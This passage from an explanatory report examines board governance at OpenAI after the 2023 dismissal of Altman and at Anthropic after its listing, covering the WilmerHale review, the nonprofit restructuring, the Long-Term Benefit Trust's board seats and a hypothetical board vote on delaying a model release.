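Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to examine the dismissal, and it hired the law firm WilmerHale. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

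The criticism of the process fits what Sutskever and Murati later said under oath. WilmerHale's conclusion about safety is harder to reconcile with Toner's testimony. She had complained that Altman withheld information about safety risks, so a loss of trust in him was partly about safety. Both accounts can be accurate if WilmerHale meant that no particular product had prompted the dismissal.

OpenAI did not publish the underlying evidence, so outsiders could not check how the firm had weighed it. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath, because in her view the firm never told the public what had really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but said he was too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

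OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board along with the review's conclusions. The bargain that kept him off the board had lasted less than four months. Three other directors joined at the same time: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Simo later became head of OpenAI's applications business and no longer sits on the board. As with the directors in Lin's study, her new job doesn't show that she had favored management before she took it.

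By May 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had eight directors. Only Taylor and D'Angelo were left from the compromise board, because Summers had resigned after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The others were Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee.

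In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to its board (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Finance experience is useful to a company preparing to go public, and startups in Ewens and Malenko's data made similar appointments at a late stage. Kolter's appointment also addresses part of Campbell's complaint, because Kolter is an AI researcher with an explicit safety role.

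### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would have received shares and pursued charitable projects, but would no longer have controlled the company. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough money.

In May 2025 Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can enforce the law on charities. The directors made the decision, but the attorneys general had power over the restructuring, which gave them a say in what the company could do.

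The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the Foundation kept control while Microsoft held about 27 per cent, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The new terms removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave it rights to technology developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, which its earlier agreements had excluded. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now held a larger stake than the nonprofit.

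David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in 2025 without properly assessing what it received in return. Musk's side paid him, and his opinion assumed their version of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more money.

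### Did the new directors favor management?

Altman proposed the three names, regained his board seat within months and soon served alongside directors whose experience was mostly in business. The directors commissioned a review that cleared the way for his return to the board, but published only a summary of it. They then backed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. On this reading, the old board's supporters accepted three respectable outsiders, but management gained nearly everything it wanted.

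The closure of two OpenAI safety teams adds some support. The company disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. It later dissolved the team preparing for artificial general intelligence. Murati also testified that her problems with Altman persisted after he came back. But executives may have reorganized the teams without asking the board, and Murati's complaints were about how Altman managed people, so neither the closures nor her testimony shows how the directors voted.

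A more favorable reading is that the compromise directors kept OpenAI together when it was close to losing most of its staff, investigated the dismissal, and added board members with experience running large organizations. They also ultimately kept the nonprofit in control. When Musk led a bid for OpenAI in early 2025, the board refused because it didn't think one person should control the mission, according to Taylor's testimony in Lopatto (2026).

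The board's rejection of Musk's bid is weak evidence of independence, because Altman opposed the bid too. The reversal of May 2025 would be much better evidence if the directors had initiated it, but OpenAI has said that the attorneys general played a large part. Altman's return is consistent with either independence or deference to management, because most employees supported him. The public record therefore shows that the directors rarely opposed management in public, but not whether they changed its plans in private.

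Several kinds of evidence would help separate the readings:

- Board papers from late 2024 and early 2025 would show whether any director objected to ending nonprofit control before the attorneys general did.
- Minutes of decisions on model releases would show whether the board had delayed a launch or attached conditions that executives opposed.
- The nominating records would show who suggested each new director, and whether the board ever appointed someone Altman did not want.
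- WilmerHale's full findings would show whether its summary left out evidence about what Altman had told the old board.

Records of what management told the new directors would be just as useful. If the directors now learn about important releases in advance and can question safety staff directly, the board has fixed the problem Toner described. The directors' better credentials may have made little difference if they still depend on Altman's account.

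### Who elects the directors now

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. The announced terms don't require investors' consent for any seat. Investors such as Microsoft can suggest candidates, as Nadella did in 2023, but the Foundation doesn't have to accept them.

A prospectus for a stock-market listing would normally describe these rights in more detail, including any power of other shareholders to refuse or remove a director. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). It has since delayed the listing, and Brockman said in November that he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready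 to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026).

The Foundation is also less separate from the company than its right to appoint directors suggests. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's, according to Courthouse News. The company's seven directors, including Altman, therefore held seven of the eight votes on who should sit on their own board.

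## How does the jointly approved seat on Anthropic's board work?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill three of the company's seven board seats alone. To fill a fourth, it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Other stockholders elect the remaining three directors, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The jointly approved seat is the closest known equivalent at an AI developer to the jointly chosen fifth seat on a startup's board, but the Trust needs the agreement of the founders rather than outside investors.

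Anthropic's public offering closed on 20 November, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Four days earlier, the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* had described the board's rules. It paraphrases the rule on the seventh seat without quoting the charter, so the charter may contain qualifications that the story omits.

The table compares the new arrangement with the one that loops described in October, before the listing.

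| Who fills the seat | Seats before the listing | Seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common stockholders other than the trust | 2 | 3 |
| Preferred stockholders | 1 | 0 |

The trust lost sole control of one seat, and the preferred investors lost the seat that Yasmin Razavi had held for them. The founders gained power over both seats. The trust may have lost less than the table suggests, because it already had an unpublished voting agreement that loops thought might bind it to appoint directors in certain ways.

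### Why some reports give the trust four seats

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* says the trust can appoint a majority of the board. Neither article mentions the committee's consent.

The company's own wording helps to reconcile these accounts. The trust holds a special share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is at least four, so if the trust can elect only three directors alone, the seventh director must also be a Class T director.

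The reports that give the trust four seats therefore probably count all the directors it elects. For one of those four, it can elect only someone the committee has accepted. The word "generally" allows for that exception.

The founders' votes don't count in the election of Class T directors, so the founders can refuse the trust's candidates for the seventh seat but can't put their own in it. The seat is jointly designated, even though only the trust nominates, because neither side can fill it without the other.

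Whether the trust controls three seats or four matters most if it loses confidence in the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and has to act through the board. On a full board, dismissing him would take four votes. The trust can choose three directors freely, but the founders' committee can refuse anyone the trust proposes as the fourth. At OpenAI in 2023, the three independent directors also needed a fourth vote, and they got it from a co-founder.

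### Who can refuse the trust's candidate?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL. Neither KSL nor the Associated Press names the other members.

Companies listed on Nasdaq normally leave nominations to independent directors, but "controlled companies" are exempt. Anthropic counts as one because the trust can elect a majority of its board. For this purpose, Anthropic includes the seventh seat in that majority, although the trust can't fill that seat alone. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations, so the trust's power over the board let a founder help decide whom the trust may appoint.

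The Associated Press expected the founders to control the committee but did not explain how its members are chosen. Under Delaware's default rules, a board creates committees and picks their members by majority vote. If Anthropic follows those rules, the seventh director would have the deciding vote on who sits on the committee that must consent to her removal. She could vote with the trust's three directors to replace Daniela Amodei on the committee with one of the four of them, and the trust might then be able to choose the seventh director's successor freely.

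The founders can prevent this by having the charter reserve places on the committee for them, or by having the committee refuse any candidate who seems likely to vote for such a change. In the second case, the committee will want to know how a candidate would vote on the board's own organization as well as on AI safety.

The founders' power over the three ordinary seats comes from another special share, Class F. Founder LLC holds this share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general stockholder vote however many shares other people own. Each founder who remains a member of the LLC has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express explains. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* works out that any four of the seven members can therefore decide the vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei have only two of those votes, so they need the support of at least two other founders.

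Outside investors would lose a director election even if they all voted together. Many of Anthropic's strategic business partners hold Class N stock, which normally has no vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charitable stockholders under irrevocable proxies, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

This could change when the founders leave. The Class F share will disappear once most of them have gone, and ordinary stockholders would then presumably elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. If those directors took over the nominating committee and the consent rule stayed, the seventh director would hold the deciding vote between investors and the trust, much as a startup's jointly chosen director does between investors and founders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to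 run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

### Term, removal and vacancies

The Associated Press does not name the seventh director. By early October, the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. The trust can now elect three directors alone, so the empty seat may be the one that came under the consent rule. The company could also have chosen Hastings, Liddell or Narasimhan for the seat under that rule.

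The seventh director probably serves for a year at a time. KSL reports that Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with three-year terms, but only after the Class F share no longer exists. Until then, the default under Delaware law is an annual election.

A one-year term gives the committee less power than it seems to. The committee could refuse to let the trust re-elect a director who had voted against the founders. But by default, Delaware directors stay in office until someone succeeds them, and the trust's choice of successor would also need the committee's approval. If the trust and the committee couldn't agree on one, the director would remain. Whichever side the director had favored would therefore have little reason to accept a more neutral replacement.

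Both sides must also agree to remove her. The trust can replace any of its other three directors if they ignore its concerns, so they have some reason to pay attention to it. It can't replace the seventh director unless the founders' committee agrees. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

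The founders can't remove her without the trust either, so she is more secure than the Mutual Director in the NVCA's model agreement.

When a seat elected by one class of stock becomes vacant, Delaware law lets the other directors elected by that class choose a replacement, unless the charter sets a different rule. At Anthropic, the trust's three directors could do this, although the committee would presumably still have to consent.

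A seat can also stay empty without a refusal. The trust left Jay Kreps's seat vacant for more than four months in 2026, although at the time it could have replaced him without anyone's consent. loops thought the trust should fill it quickly.

It isn't clear whether the chief executive kept the tie-breaking power that the old charter gave him. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before going public. The Associated Press calls the seventh director's vote "potentially tie-breaking". That fits either rule, because a full board of seven wouldn't normally need the chief executive to break a tie.

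Rijo reports that Anthropic filed its charter, its bylaws and its agreements with the trust and the founders as exhibits to the registration statement. Those documents should settle the remaining questions about the tie-break, the committee's membership and vacancies.

### Three votes on delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a new model. The trust's three directors want two more months of testing, and the three directors elected by other stockholders want to release it now. The table shows the results under both possible rules on ties if all six attend and vote this way and the chief executive supports the release.

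| Seventh seat | Votes for and against delay | If a release needs board approval | If executives can release unless the board stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director sides with the trust's three | 4–3 | Delayed | Delayed |
| Director sides with the other three | 3–4 | Released | Released |
| Empty, with no tie-break | 3–3 | Delayed | Released |
| Empty, with the chief executive breaking ties | 3–3, then he decides | Released | Released |

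On a full board, the seventh director, the founders' bloc and the trust's bloc have equal formal power, each with a Shapley-Shubik index of one third. If the seventh seat is empty and the chief executive breaks ties, the founders' bloc has an index of one and the trust's bloc has zero.

The tie-break therefore affects whom the committee will accept. If Amodei still has it, the founders can refuse every cautious candidate, because they lose no votes while the seat is empty. But if he has lost it and releases need the board's approval, the trust's three directors could block every release until someone filled the seat. The founders would then have good reason to accept a cautious candidate quickly.

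The money at stake gives some idea of the pressure on the director. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If the new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, delaying it by two months would cost the company about $1.1 billion in sales.

A delay could cost more than that if it affected the company's funding. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic withheld from the public version of the contract. The seventh director would need to see those targets to judge whether a delay put the funding at risk. Google could therefore influence her vote without any say in who held the seat. Microsoft had similar influence at OpenAI in 2023, when its job offers to staff put pressure on a board where it had no vote.

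The founders might instead be the side that wants the delay. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. If the founders' directors wanted two more months and the trust's directors, satisfied with the existing tests, pressed for a release, the seventh director would still decide the vote.

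Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members have included the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The three directors it had chosen by then are best known for their work in business and government. They would not necessarily oppose a delay. Narasimhan, for example, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he is used to products that have to wait for test results.

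### How the power to dissolve the trust affects her vote

NPR reports that the trust can be dissolved with the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. A vote to delay a model's release may therefore not end the dispute. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

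NPR doesn't say whether the founders' 50.1 per cent counts toward the shareholder majority. If it does, the founders need no one else's votes. But Tallarita and Mowshowitz describe the founders as acting together with employees, which suggests that employees' votes matter. Anthropic planned to give employees other than the co-founders a class of stock with votes on only certain matters.

NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each. If a delay cut the share price by 10 per cent, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. Each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion and would lose over $2 billion, although the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its emphasis on safety, so they might support a delay anyway, but Tallarita worries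 that the listing has made doing so much more expensive for them.

The seventh director can expect the founders to dissolve the trust only if a delay would hurt them more than a public fight over it. Suppose six of the seven founders think dissolving the trust would do as much damage as a four-month delay, because customers and staff would lose confidence in the company. The seventh founder would tolerate a nine-month delay before dissolving it. Since all seven must agree, the director can vote for a delay of up to nine months without putting the trust at risk. If the seventh founder came to agree with the others, the limit would fall to four months.

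The unanimity rule therefore gives her considerable protection, because the founders can't act against her until even the most patient of them agrees. A stockholder vote also takes time to arrange, and a two-month delay might be nearly over before the founders could hold one. The threat would matter more in a dispute over a long pause, or if the same director kept voting against the founders.

Outside investors have less power over the trust than Anthropic originally gave stockholders. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described this as a "failsafe" to protect stockholders, with a threshold that would rise over time. Under the rule NPR describes, any one founder can stop the investors from dissolving the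 trust, so the seventh director has more reason to worry about losing the founders' support than the investors'.

### The case for the structure and the case against it

Anthropic created the trust to make directors accountable to someone other than stockholders. The founders' special share instead makes it harder for an outsider to force a merger or remove directors through a stockholder vote, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports from the prospectus.

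Neither of these arguments explains why the founders need a veto over a director the trust nominates. One reason might be that the trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside the trust can vote them out. If the trust had sole control of four seats, a few poor choices of trustee could give the wrong people control of the company. The founders know the technology well and could block an appointment they thought reckless. OpenAI's experience also suggests that directors who overrule a company's founders may not prevail if the staff side with the founders.

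The main objection is that some of the founders run the company. The seventh director's most important job is to decide whether to stop the executives when the trust's directors think they are making a dangerous mistake. Those executives include the chief executive and a member of the committee that can reject a candidate for the seat. A startup's founders usually have a similar veto, but its investors have their own money at stake and can refuse to provide more, while the trust has no money to withhold.

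Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objected to the structure for a different reason. He said it "keeps full power in the hands of the seven founders" and leaves no room for shareholder activism, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. This overstates the founders' position on the board, since the trust elects three directors without them and nominates the seventh, but he is right that outside shareholders can do little. Giving outside shareholders the veto instead, however, would have the trust and investors competing over the seat, and investors may have even less reason than the founders to accept a costly delay.

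Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about it. Neither side's veto would solve this problem, because if the founders and the trustees share that belief, they could easily agree on a seventh director who shares it too. That director would be neutral between the two sides, but the public would still have no one on the board who doubted their assumptions.

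No contested vote on Anthropic's board is publicly known, so no direct evidence shows how the seventh director would act in one. In the nearest precedent, which predates the listing, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. In June it released a related model for general use, with additional safeguards. Gadinis told NPR that the company could hold Mythos back for several months because the trust and the founders agreed. He added that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time, so waiting hurt them less than it would have if a competitor were ahead.
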